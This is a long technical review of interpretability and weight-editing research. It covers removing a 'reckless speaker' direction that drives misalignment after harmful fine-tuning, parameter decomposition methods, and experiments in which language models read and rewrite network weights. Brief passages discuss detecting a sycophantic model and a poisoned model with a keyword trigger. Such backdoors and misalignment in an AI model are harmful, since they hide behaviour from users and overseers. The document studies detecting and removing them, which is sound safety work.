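Nadaf tested the link between concept and weights more directly. Before any harmful training, he ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers preceded by one of two instructions, which described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Since the answers were the same, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. He extracted the main directions of difference separately for four subjects. The directions from different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would, so the model already had something like a general representation of a reckless speaker.

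He then removed these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which may partly explain the drop in misaligned answers.

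When Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight gradient instead, misalignment was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the intervention. Three ways of editing the weights after training also failed. After the most precise of these edits, about 97 per cent of the activation pattern re-formed within the directions he had cleared. All these results come from one model, but the algebra of projection suggests a reason. The original weights could already write these directions to the residual stream, so training only had to change the inputs to those weights. Blocking the directions in the weight changes doesn't stop the original weights from writing them, and comparing activations doesn't show which of the original weights do so.

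## Splitting trained weights into interpretable components

Nadaf could find the reckless speaker in a model's activations, but not the weights that produced it. Part of the difficulty is that trained weights have no obvious parts, since one hidden unit or attention head may serve several unrelated functions. Parameter decomposition tries to find better parts by writing the network's full set of weights as a sum of parameter components. These are chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them and each does one thing that a person can name. If the shop's chatbot had a component for offering refunds, an editor could weaken that behaviour by subtracting some of the component from the weights.

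Sparse autoencoders split up activations, which are the results of a computation. Transcoders approximate an MLP layer with a wider layer whose units are easier to interpret. In both cases the interpretable parts belong to a separate network, so anyone editing the model still has to work out which of the original weights to change. Parameter components add up to the original weights, so removing one directly changes those weights.

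### How the method works

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent, which responds to input along the direction v_c and produces output along the direction u_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The matrix Δ is the remainder, so the sum always equals the trained weights exactly, and training keeps Δ small. Subcomponents that work together can form a full parameter component, but Bushnaq and colleagues seldom grouped them, because most made sense individually.

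A second network, trained at the same time, takes the model's activations and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there. An importance of 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. To enforce this, training multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r lies between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the model's next-word probabilities. If g is 1, m is always 1. If g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1. Some of the tests draw r at random, while others use an optimiser, the adversary, to search for the values that do the most damage. Δ always has an importance of 0. A further penalty on g keeps the number of important subcomponents low.

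The output has to stay the same under every combination of removals, because otherwise an input can seem to need fewer subcomponents than it does. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, with one subcomponent that copies the first coordinate and another that copies the second. The input (1,1) needs both. Now add a third subcomponent with ½ in every entry. It maps (1,1) to (1,1) by itself, so this input seems to need only one subcomponent. Δ has to cancel the third subcomponent to keep the sum equal to W. Removing all the unimportant parts together would not reveal the problem, because the third subcomponent alone gives the right output. The adversary can reveal it by removing Δ and keeping the first two subcomponents, which changes the output to (2,2). In the extreme case, every training text would get its own subcomponent, and the decomposition would be a lookup table.

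A rank-one matrix can also serve two unrelated functions, for example by responding to one thing when v·x is positive and another when it is negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this and added a penalty that favours splitting such subcomponents. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 on n tokens in a batch and 0 on the rest, its penalty is n·log₂(1 + n). The penalty is 25.4 for one subcomponent that matters on eight tokens, but totals 18.6 for two that matter on four tokens each.

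### Earlier versions and toy models

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Each component was as large as the entire network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate which components mattered, kept the top k, and trained these to reproduce the network's output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out that nobody knows the right k for a realistic network in advance, that the method worked only within a narrow range of settings, and that gradients are often a poor guide to importance. Their version introduced the rank-one subcomponents, the trained importance predictor and the random removals.

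The tests used toy networks small enough that the experimenter already knows the mechanisms, so each component's label is the input feature it handles. The method found the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the first paper and in two harder ones. One of these compresses five input features into two numbers, passes them through an identity matrix, and then reconstructs the features. In the first and last matrices, the method finds one subcomponent per feature. It splits the identity matrix into two subcomponents that are always active, but any two perpendicular directions would work equally well, so a rank-two mechanism has no single correct split even when the experimenter knows exactly what it does.

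Training with random removals was not enough for language models, because a random draw is unlikely to hit the worst combination. Bushnaq and colleagues found that adversarially chosen removals could do far more damage to decompositions trained this way than random removals did, so the 2026 version uses adversarial training.

### A language model in ten thousand parts

The language model has four transformer blocks and 28 million weights, not counting the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 matrices, and training used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 are important at each token. In the table, prediction error is the standard training loss on new text. The last column shows how far through its training, as a percentage, the original model had the same error.

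| What runs | Prediction error | Equivalent training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |

The subcomponents together contain nearly everything the model learned, but the 205 that supposedly matter at a token don't fully account for its predictions. The gap is larger when the adversary searches for harmful removals. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' next-word probabilities differ, and is 0 if they are identical. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an unlimited adversary could add up thousands of tiny, accidental effects that never combine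 in practice.

The importance predictor is a large uninterpreted network. Its published dimensions imply more than 400 million weights, many times the number in the model it helps to explain. Someone editing the model can subtract a subcomponent without the predictor, but relies on it to find out when that subcomponent matters.

A language model labels each subcomponent by summarising the texts on which the subcomponent is important, and the researchers check examples themselves. They also test whether those texts have something in common by adding one that doesn't belong and asking a judge model to find it. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder units. The automatic labels were sometimes wrong. The labels for two subcomponents in an attention layer left out that they respond mainly to the position just after the first token of a text.

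### Whether a label predicts the effect of an edit

A subcomponent may respond strongly to an input without affecting the model's answer. For example, one query subcomponent (part of how an attention layer decides which earlier tokens to use) responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but the model doesn't need it in "the challenge is enormous". It usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, because attention also requires a matching key subcomponent at the earlier token. Someone editing the model who relied on the label "linking verbs" would expect removing the subcomponent to affect far more sentences than it does.

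Other labels predicted the effect well. The model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Removing two subcomponents associated with closing angle brackets lowered this to 0.046 and raised the probability of other closing symbols, such as ")". The model evidently still predicted a closing symbol, as one would expect if these subcomponents help choose the kind of bracket. Another subcomponent is important on almost every token and seems to direct attention to recent text. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had been attending to them. A method that treats each head as a unit would have missed that this mechanism is spread across several heads.

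Finding all the subcomponents a prediction depends on is much harder. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents on, this rises to 0.895. The six have a simple interpretation, in which one group carries the princess's gender forward and another detects "lost" as a word that often precedes a pronoun. But when the adversary can choose how much of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability falls below 0.0005. A search that accounts for the adversary keeps 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary can lower the probability to 0.443. The six are sufficient in one artificial setting, like many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for XOR.

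Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction so that the model would complete every emoticon as the surprised face ":o". If ô is the unit vector for the token "o", the edit replaces uvᵀ with −αôvᵀ. The minus sign is needed because v·x is negative on emoticons. With α = 3 and v·x = −2, for example, the edited subcomponent adds 6ô to the output.

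The edit worked, but fine-tuning a low-rank adapter on 947 examples achieved the same success with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, the adapter disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed unrelated text more. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and the example cherry-picked. The scoring is also a weak test of whether the subcomponent's label is accurate, because it counts successes where the subcomponent is active rather than where an emoticon appears. If the subcomponent also responded to some ordinary colons, turning those into ":o" would have counted as success.

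### Decomposing only the behaviour of interest

Someone who wants to change one behaviour doesn't need labels for the whole model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only what a model uses on chosen target texts. Training on those texts alone would leave too much undetermined, as with prompt patches fitted to too few examples, so removing a subcomponent could damage the model's behaviour on other inputs.

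They therefore also train on ordinary text, where Δ stays fully on and handles all computation not required for the target texts. On target texts, the adversary can remove Δ, so the subcomponents must be able to perform the computation without it. The importance penalty applies to both kinds of text, which discourages subcomponents from interfering where they aren't needed. In a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, targeting three input features recovered exactly the three corresponding mechanisms, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

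For the four-block language model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. Using about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition, they found 1,638 subcomponents, with a KL divergence of 0.45 under adversarial removal. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but not on other languages (2 or more), and on English it mostly predicted "the".

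Deleting all 1,638 subcomponents would have damaged other abilities too, so the researchers looked for ones that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere, and labelled these by inspection. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time made the model worse at CSS and left its performance in other languages unchanged. Someone who had labelled that subcomponent just "indentation" would have wrongly expected its removal to damage Python as well.

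The most convincing edits come from a 12-block model with 85 million weights, again not counting the token vectors. The model had memorised two common Python import lines, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents for them, some specific to one library. Removing those specific to one library erased its completion, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When the same lines were decomposed without ordinary text, removing any of the resulting subcomponents had heavy side effects.

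Vigouroux and Sharkey then exchanged the outputs of two subcomponents, turning

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ into u₂v₁ᵀ + u₁v₂ᵀ,

with some rescaling. If the first detects the numpy line and writes "np", and the second does the same for pandas and "pd", the edited model should mix up the abbreviations. They chose two such pairs in advance, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP layer, and tried no others. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and their predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where the original predicted "np" for unrelated reasons. Training had never rewarded the decomposition for surviving such an exchange, so its success is good evidence that the labels describe what these parts do. ROME has to search for a vector that produces the new answer, whereas here the model already contained one.

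These are short, memorised phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit. The decomposition can also miss backup mechanisms, so an editor who deletes a fact this way could leave a working copy behind. If two parts of a model can each supply an answer, the penalty on importance encourages training to keep only one, and the other ends up in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model trained to copy a number in two separate layers, where the decomposition missed many of the duplicated subcomponents. Their test showed some sign of the problem in the CSS decomposition but none in the numpy and pandas one.

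### Whether two runs find the same parts

If a subcomponent is a real part of the model, a second decomposition from a different random start should find it too. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the full decomposition more than once and matched each subcomponent in one run to the closest one in another. The runs agreed only partly. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the output directions and 0.51 for the input directions, according to Vigouroux and Sharkey.

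Targeted runs agreed more closely, especially on what each subcomponent detects. As a further check, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-block model for the numpy line, for the pandas line, and for both together. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the two single-line decompositions.

But those two lines use at least 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition of the same model. When two mechanisms always operate together on the target texts, training doesn't favor separating them and may merge them into one. How finely a decomposition divides the model therefore depends on the texts the researcher supplies. Disagreement between runs can also be harmless, as with the identity matrix, which can be split in many ways that all add up to the same matrix. It still matters for editing, because deleting one part of an arbitrary split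 has a different effect in each run.

### Using activations to choose the parts

Weights can be decomposed in many ways, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses activations to choose among them. It pairs each component, a single rank-one matrix, with one feature of a sparse autoencoder trained at the same time. A component is on exactly when its feature is active. The active components are trained to reproduce the output of the original weight matrix, which is a more direct signal than the output of the whole model many layers later. The method drops the requirement that components sum to the original weights, as well as the tests that remove components at random or adversarially.

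This made it practical to decompose much larger models, though only one matrix at a time. In Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights, Cao and colleagues decomposed an attention output matrix into 36,864 components, of which about 32 are active at each token. They compared the result with VPD and with a transcoder, which they reinterpret as a kind of parameter decomposition.

The editing test takes a feature from a separately trained autoencoder, subtracts the components that affect it most from the weights, and measures how much of the total change in features falls on that feature. A second measure divides this share by the share obtained by subtracting an equal number of random components. The table gives results for Qwen and for a matrix from Gemma 2 2B. In the first test, a judge model has to find the text that doesn't belong, and guessing scores 0.2.

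| Test | Model | Paired with features | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd text found | Qwen | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| | Gemma | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Share of change on target | Qwen | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| | Gemma | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Share relative to random removal | Qwen | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| | Gemma | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

On Qwen, the edits were 6.7 times as focused as random ones, but about 95 per cent of the change still fell on features other than the target. Some spillover is to be expected when there are tens of thousands of other features to disturb, but the edits are still far less specific than a shop would need to change one policy. Cao and colleagues give no reconstruction error for this matrix, so it is unclear how much of the matrix's computation the 32 active components account for.

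Cao and colleagues conclude that VPD yields uninterpretable components in larger models. This is a serious criticism, but it rests on their own runs, which used the same penalty weights for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning several settings for each model. Cao and colleagues also tried ignoring low importances and adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically, but neither helped much.

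The two groups also disagree about which requirements are worth keeping. When Cao and colleagues added the sum-to-weights requirement to their transcoder on Qwen, its score for finding the odd text fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Adding random removals instead lowered it to 0.22. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the removals prevent the lookup-table cheat. When they varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the units they were given. Cao and colleagues accept that the removals may prevent such splitting and make edits more independent, but found them difficult to add to their own method. Without the sum-to-weights requirement, a component is not guaranteed to be part of the matrix, so subtracting it may add something new instead of removing something already there.

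Parameter components are not clearly better than activation features at describing a model. Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents reproduced the four-block model's behaviour with fewer active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective. The transcoders, however, overfit more to their training objective. Cao and colleagues' two methods are about equally interpretable on Qwen, and each comes out ahead in one of the comparisons with random edits.

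Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, a model whose attention heads other researchers had studied on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One head helps the model avoid answering "John" by attending to the name's second appearance. Removing one pair of components from that head largely suppressed this attention. The components' labels remained broad, such as "names" or "token following a name", and Cao and colleagues found no component specific to Mary in the head that copies her name to the answer. Someone editing the model could use such components to change how it handles names in general, but not one person's name.

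So far, researchers have decomposed finished models rather than weight changes. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest describing each training step by which known subcomponents it strengthens or weakens, or decomposing the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. For the shop, this might show that last year's conversations strengthened the subcomponent for offering refunds. But agreement between runs is about 0.5, so a second decomposition could describe the same weight change differently, and someone would have to test both descriptions on the chatbot.

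## First reports of language models reading and rewriting raw weights

Every decomposition in the previous section needed its own training run. In November 2026, four researchers at MIT instead asked a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to work out what small networks do, repair ones that fail, and write new ones from scratch. They concluded in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) that such models can "natively" read and write weights.

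The significance of these results depends on what Astra had access to. In some experiments it was given only a long list of numbers. In others it could analyse the weights with Python code, as a human researcher would, and in a few it could also run a limited number of forward passes, each of which puts a batch of inputs through the network. The table follows the classification of the experiments in Honnibal (2026), *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*.

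| Task | Weights in network | Raw numbers only | Python | Runs the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Yes | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Yes | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Name a text model's language | 7.2 million | No | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a car controller | 172,000 | Yes, plus one recorded failure | No | No | 0 to 100% success |
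| Write players for three small games | 20,000 | Nothing to read | No | No | 517 points on Breakout |
| Write a Go player | 1.5 million | Nothing to read | Yes | 0–50 passes | Beat small trained networks |
| Pick the sycophantic model of two | 270 million | No | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, seeing attention patterns | 270 million | No | Yes | Up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | No | Yes | 50 passes | 7.9 to 48.1% |
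| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | No | Yes | 50 passes | Failed |

Honnibal complains that the post's summary begins with what Astra can do "just by looking at the raw weights" and then introduces the Qwen result with "Likewise", although Astra used Python and forward passes for Qwen. Astra used different techniques to write a small network from scratch and to improve a large one. A single technique that could do both would suggest a deep understanding of weights.

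### Naming what a network does

For the first experiment, Takehi and colleagues trained networks to play four simplified arcade games on a 10 by 10 grid. They gave Astra each network's 17,253 weights as text. Astra identified all four games, reporting 99 per cent confidence for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

The prompt helped the model a lot by labelling the inputs. Each of the grid's 100 squares has five inputs, labelled with roles such as "agent" (the player), moving objects and obstacles. Each input feeds 32 hidden units, so 5 × 100 × 32 = 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to a labelled square. In the Breakout network, the large "agent" weights lie along the bottom row, which suggests a paddle. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to turn the same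 weights into a heatmap, and expects that most people could name at least three of the games from the pictures.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) similarly notes that the image generators' last layer connects hidden units directly to pixels, so its weights already look something like the shape. Astra also described outlines, although the generators produce filled shapes.

Astra was still using the weights, not just guessing. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated these experiments in a three-day sprint that began the day after the post appeared. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models fell to chance.

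A single success can be misleading, though. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported that a much smaller open model could also name the games. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model, it was right in 50 of 132 runs, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights. It picks up something from the weights, but any one answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Its confidence would not help identify the right answers if it resembles DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks with a median confidence of 80 per cent.

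With Python, Astra could read some parts of larger networks exactly. Takehi and colleagues trained three small text models on different languages and removed their input and output layers, which would have revealed the alphabet. Astra named the correct language in all six attempts, with a stated confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. It also multiplied certain weight matrices together to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, and in all three models its list matched the heads that measurements had identified. Maier considers this the strongest part of the experiment, but notes that human researchers had published the method years earlier.

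Sycophancy was much harder to identify. A game network's inputs have names and grid positions, but a language model's weights have no label for sycophancy. Astra had to say which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M flattered its users, and from the weights alone it failed in all four attempts, even with Python. It was then shown the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, but not what the models wrote, and it picked the right model in all three pairs. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

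### The fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B

The most publicised result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that can reason at length before answering. When it does, it often gets stuck in a loop, repeating the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Its developers warn about such loops in the model's documentation.

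Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed Astra's edit from the logs that Takehi and colleagues published. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one productive and one looping text, and ran them through the model. It then subtracted the average residual stream on the productive texts from the average on the looping texts and scaled the result to length 1, which gave it an ordinary concept direction u for looping.

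Astra then changed what the MLP in layers 15 and 19 can write along u. The edit replaces a column wⱼ of the second matrix, which is one hidden unit's value, by

wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u.

With α = 1, this is the projection described in the theory section. A larger α reverses the column's component along u. If u = (1,0) and wⱼ = (2,1), the column becomes (0,1) with α = 1 and (−10,1) with α = 6. With α = 6, a unit that pushed the model towards looping instead pushes it away from looping, five times as strongly.

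Astra chose α and the columns by trial and error on practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33 |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48 |
| All columns, random direction | 12.5 |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55 |

The random direction did almost nothing, so the effect depends on u. The edit in the last row became the final one. It changes 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent, and the score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent.

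These gains come almost entirely from ending the loops. Takehi and colleagues say that the edit removed an obstacle and added no ability. Their control model, Gemma 3 270M, supports this. It rarely loops, and Astra's edits only raised its score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. Qwen can also avoid most of the loops without any edit. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a re-run in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 per cent with its long reasoning switched off, which is the default. Curtis Pyke, another critic, found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how the model picks each next word.

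The edit is also less novel than it looked. The change to each matrix is a rank-one update uvᵀ, where vⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ) for the edited columns and zero for the rest. The update adds (v·h)u to the residual stream at every token, where h is the vector of hidden-unit activations. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) identify this as activation steering whose strength depends on the input. They add that Astra's prompt had listed looping as a possible problem but included no fix. Goedecke would have tried the same steps by hand.

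Barry replaced the longest part of Astra's search with a standard optimisation. He marked tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, and looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens and |v·h| ≤ ε on productive ones.

The first condition makes the edit work and the second makes it specific. No v meets every condition exactly, so the program penalises violations. Each solution took about a minute, compared with the eight hours Astra had spent on v, and the edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's. In Barry's tests, Astra's edit scored 50.9 per cent on MATH-500, the program's edit scored 51.7, and a version that computed u from Qwen's own answers scored 47.8. Barry kept Astra's choice of layers, so part of the solution still came from Astra. But Takehi and colleagues had described their results as well beyond what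 one would expect from conventional algorithms, and that claim is hard to defend for this edit.

It is also unclear how reliably Astra finds such an edit. Takehi and colleagues ran it only once for each number of forward passes, and Maier notes that nobody knows how different a second run would be. The edited model scored 49.0 per cent on IFEval with 10 passes. With 25, it scored 39.9 per cent on the same test and only 14.1 per cent on MATH-500. Maier credits the group for releasing every prompt, reply and piece of code, which let a Hugging Face engineer rebuild the edited model and let Barry see what Astra had tried.

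The repaired car controller is better evidence that a model can edit weights by reading alone. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, and the trained network had failed all 256 attempts. Without using Python or running forward passes, Astra read the weights and a record of one failure, then changed 3.5 per cent of the weights. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 tests. This is the post's only experiment in which Astra corrected trained weights from the raw numbers, and it involved one edit to one controller.

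### Writing a game player from the rules

Writing a network from scratch is a different problem because there are no trained weights to understand. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the rules and source code of three miniature Atari games, and it had to reply with 20,486 weights for each without running any code or testing the network. Its Breakout player averaged 517 points, while a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error learning method. Astra's networks scored 53 in the other two games, below the trained networks' 55 in Asterix and 89 in Seaquest.

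Goworek and colleagues asked for three more Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did slightly better on Asterix than in the original experiment, with an average of 66, but scored about half its original result on Seaquest. The comparison with PPO makes Astra look too strong, since other researchers have reported 679 points on Breakout for a well-tuned version of PPO, although their set-up may differ.

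Astra might have remembered a Breakout network from its training data. To rule this out, Goworek and colleagues made two altered versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these, respectively. The networks it wrote for the altered games averaged 515 on both, so it must have worked from the code it was given.

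Maier had pointed out that an obvious comparison was missing, with the same strategy written as an ordinary program. Goworek and colleagues made this comparison by asking several models for both a Python program and weights. The table shows average Breakout scores.

| Model | Released | Python program | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580.2 | 30.9 |
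| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 78.7 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626.1 | 112.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 695.7 | 456.9 |

Opus 5.5's figure for weights is low because two of its three attempts ran out of room before it had written any weights, and the third scored 336. Each program score comes from a single program, but Opus 5 could clearly devise a good strategy before models could express one as weights. Astra's new ability is translating a strategy into weights, though the program still plays better than the weights do.

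In the Go experiment, Astra also designed rules, about captures and safe groups of stones, and built them into a network of 1.5 million weights, this time with Python. The network won 26 to 43 per cent of its games against a PPO network of the same size when Astra built it without running any forward passes, and 70 to 79 per cent when Astra had 50 passes to test and correct it.

Many tasks that people use neural networks for have no such rules. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without showing it any images. The three networks classified 55.7, 47.2 and 46.0 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They recognised most zeros and ones but only about a fifth of nines. A simple template method, which compares each image with the average picture of each digit, scored 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same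 shape scored 96.7 per cent.

Astra hadn't memorised these networks either, since it did equally well on digits turned on their side. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, then combined them into several hand-drawn variants of each digit. This method works almost purely from concepts, and on this task it does worse than a few lines of averaging code because a person's idea of a nine leaves out much of how people write nines.

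### Reading a written network back

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero, and the network uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of the nonzero weights are in the hundreds, so the units they feed switch fully on or off. In a network trained with PPO, nearly every weight is nonzero, typically around 0.08.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5, working separately, to translate this network into a Python program. Both could use code to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network, any of its layers, or the game. Within six minutes, each had written a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network.

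The two models gave the same account of how the network works. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights, so their account passes a strict form of the prediction test from the first section.

Even without any information about the game, both models worked out that the inputs form a 10 by 10 grid and wrote programs that reproduced the network's output in every board situation. Opus 5.5 also named the ball and the paddle. Both models translated weaker networks written by other models just as exactly, including one that scored 1 point. GPT-5.6 Sol can't write a strong Breakout network, but it could still translate Astra's.

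Opus 5.5's own network matches its rules only on boards that can occur in a real game, because its units have smaller weights and don't always switch fully. The four-input example in the theory section has a similar limit. Astra's network follows its rules even on impossible boards.

### Reading networks that came from training

A plan can evidently be recovered from a network that was written from it. Goworek and colleagues recovered much less from trained networks. They used PPO to train players for three games that were not in the original experiment, so that Astra couldn't have seen the weights, and asked Astra to describe each player.

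The simplest game was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action. Astra found the three-by-three pattern of holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network, trained for less time, used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it and avoiding the "do nothing" action.

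In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fires at it. Astra correctly described something that moves down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row, but it never identified the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger each time. In the third game, the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra worked this out in one run out of three. It reasoned that since the weights for those actions are strong but the player never leaves the row, the actions must do something other than move the player, and it gave this idea 64 per cent confidence.

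Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra mostly reads the input layer. Training hardly changes the weights of squares where nothing ever appears, so that layer shows where things are on the board, but not what the actions do.

The contrast with the Breakout translation is suggestive, but the two tests differed in more than the origin of the weights. The models had Python and usually the rules of the game for the translation, whereas Astra had only the numbers for the trained games. A fairer comparison would give Astra Python and a PPO network and ask it to write a program that makes the same moves as the network. With Python and a known method, Astra could read at least one mechanism that training produced, the copying heads in the text models.

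Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained small image classifiers, with about 125,000 weights each, on five image datasets. He then gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of a network's weights as text and asked which dataset it had been trained on or, in a revised version, what the images show and what each output means. Claude had no tools. The prompt labeled the three input channels only as red, green and blue, and did not name the outputs.

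Some of the language model's calculations were accurate. It correctly inferred from running averages stored in one network that training had stopped after about three steps. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it found that the last layer separates four of the ten outputs from the other six. These groups correspond to the dataset's four vehicle classes and six animal classes. It identified the dataset as CIFAR-10 with about 90 per cent confidence.

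Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were numbers 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network classified pictures as well as before, and the model used the weights to find the same grouping in its new position. But it named the outputs from memory in the usual CIFAR-10 order. It called output 2 "bird" when it was now "aeroplane", and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

The same tendency explains its other mistakes. It identified all three networks trained on photographs of fast food as CIFAR-10 networks. It mistook Japanese characters for ordinary digits. It described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and suggested "frog" for an output favoured by a feature that responds most to trees. Even when Ahmed shuffled all the weights, its best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45 per cent confidence.

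Ahmed describes this kind of reading as local arithmetic plus priors, meaning that the model does sums at the edges of the network and fills in the rest from its knowledge of familiar datasets. The model reported studying the first and last layers closely but only sampling the middle, and several of its claims about how signals pass through the network were false. Ahmed tested only Opus 5.5, not Astra, on one kind of network, and ran most tests once. He does not think his results refute Takehi and colleagues. The results are consistent with the Turing Institute's games, where labels on the input layer supplied the meaning that Opus 5.5 had to guess in his tests.

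### Looking for a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues suggested that models like Astra might audit a network for hidden problems without running it, but didn't test this. Goworek and colleagues tested it on language models with 190 million weights. They poisoned one model to write gibberish whenever a particular keyword appears, then asked Astra which of two models was poisoned. Astra could open the weight files but could not run code.

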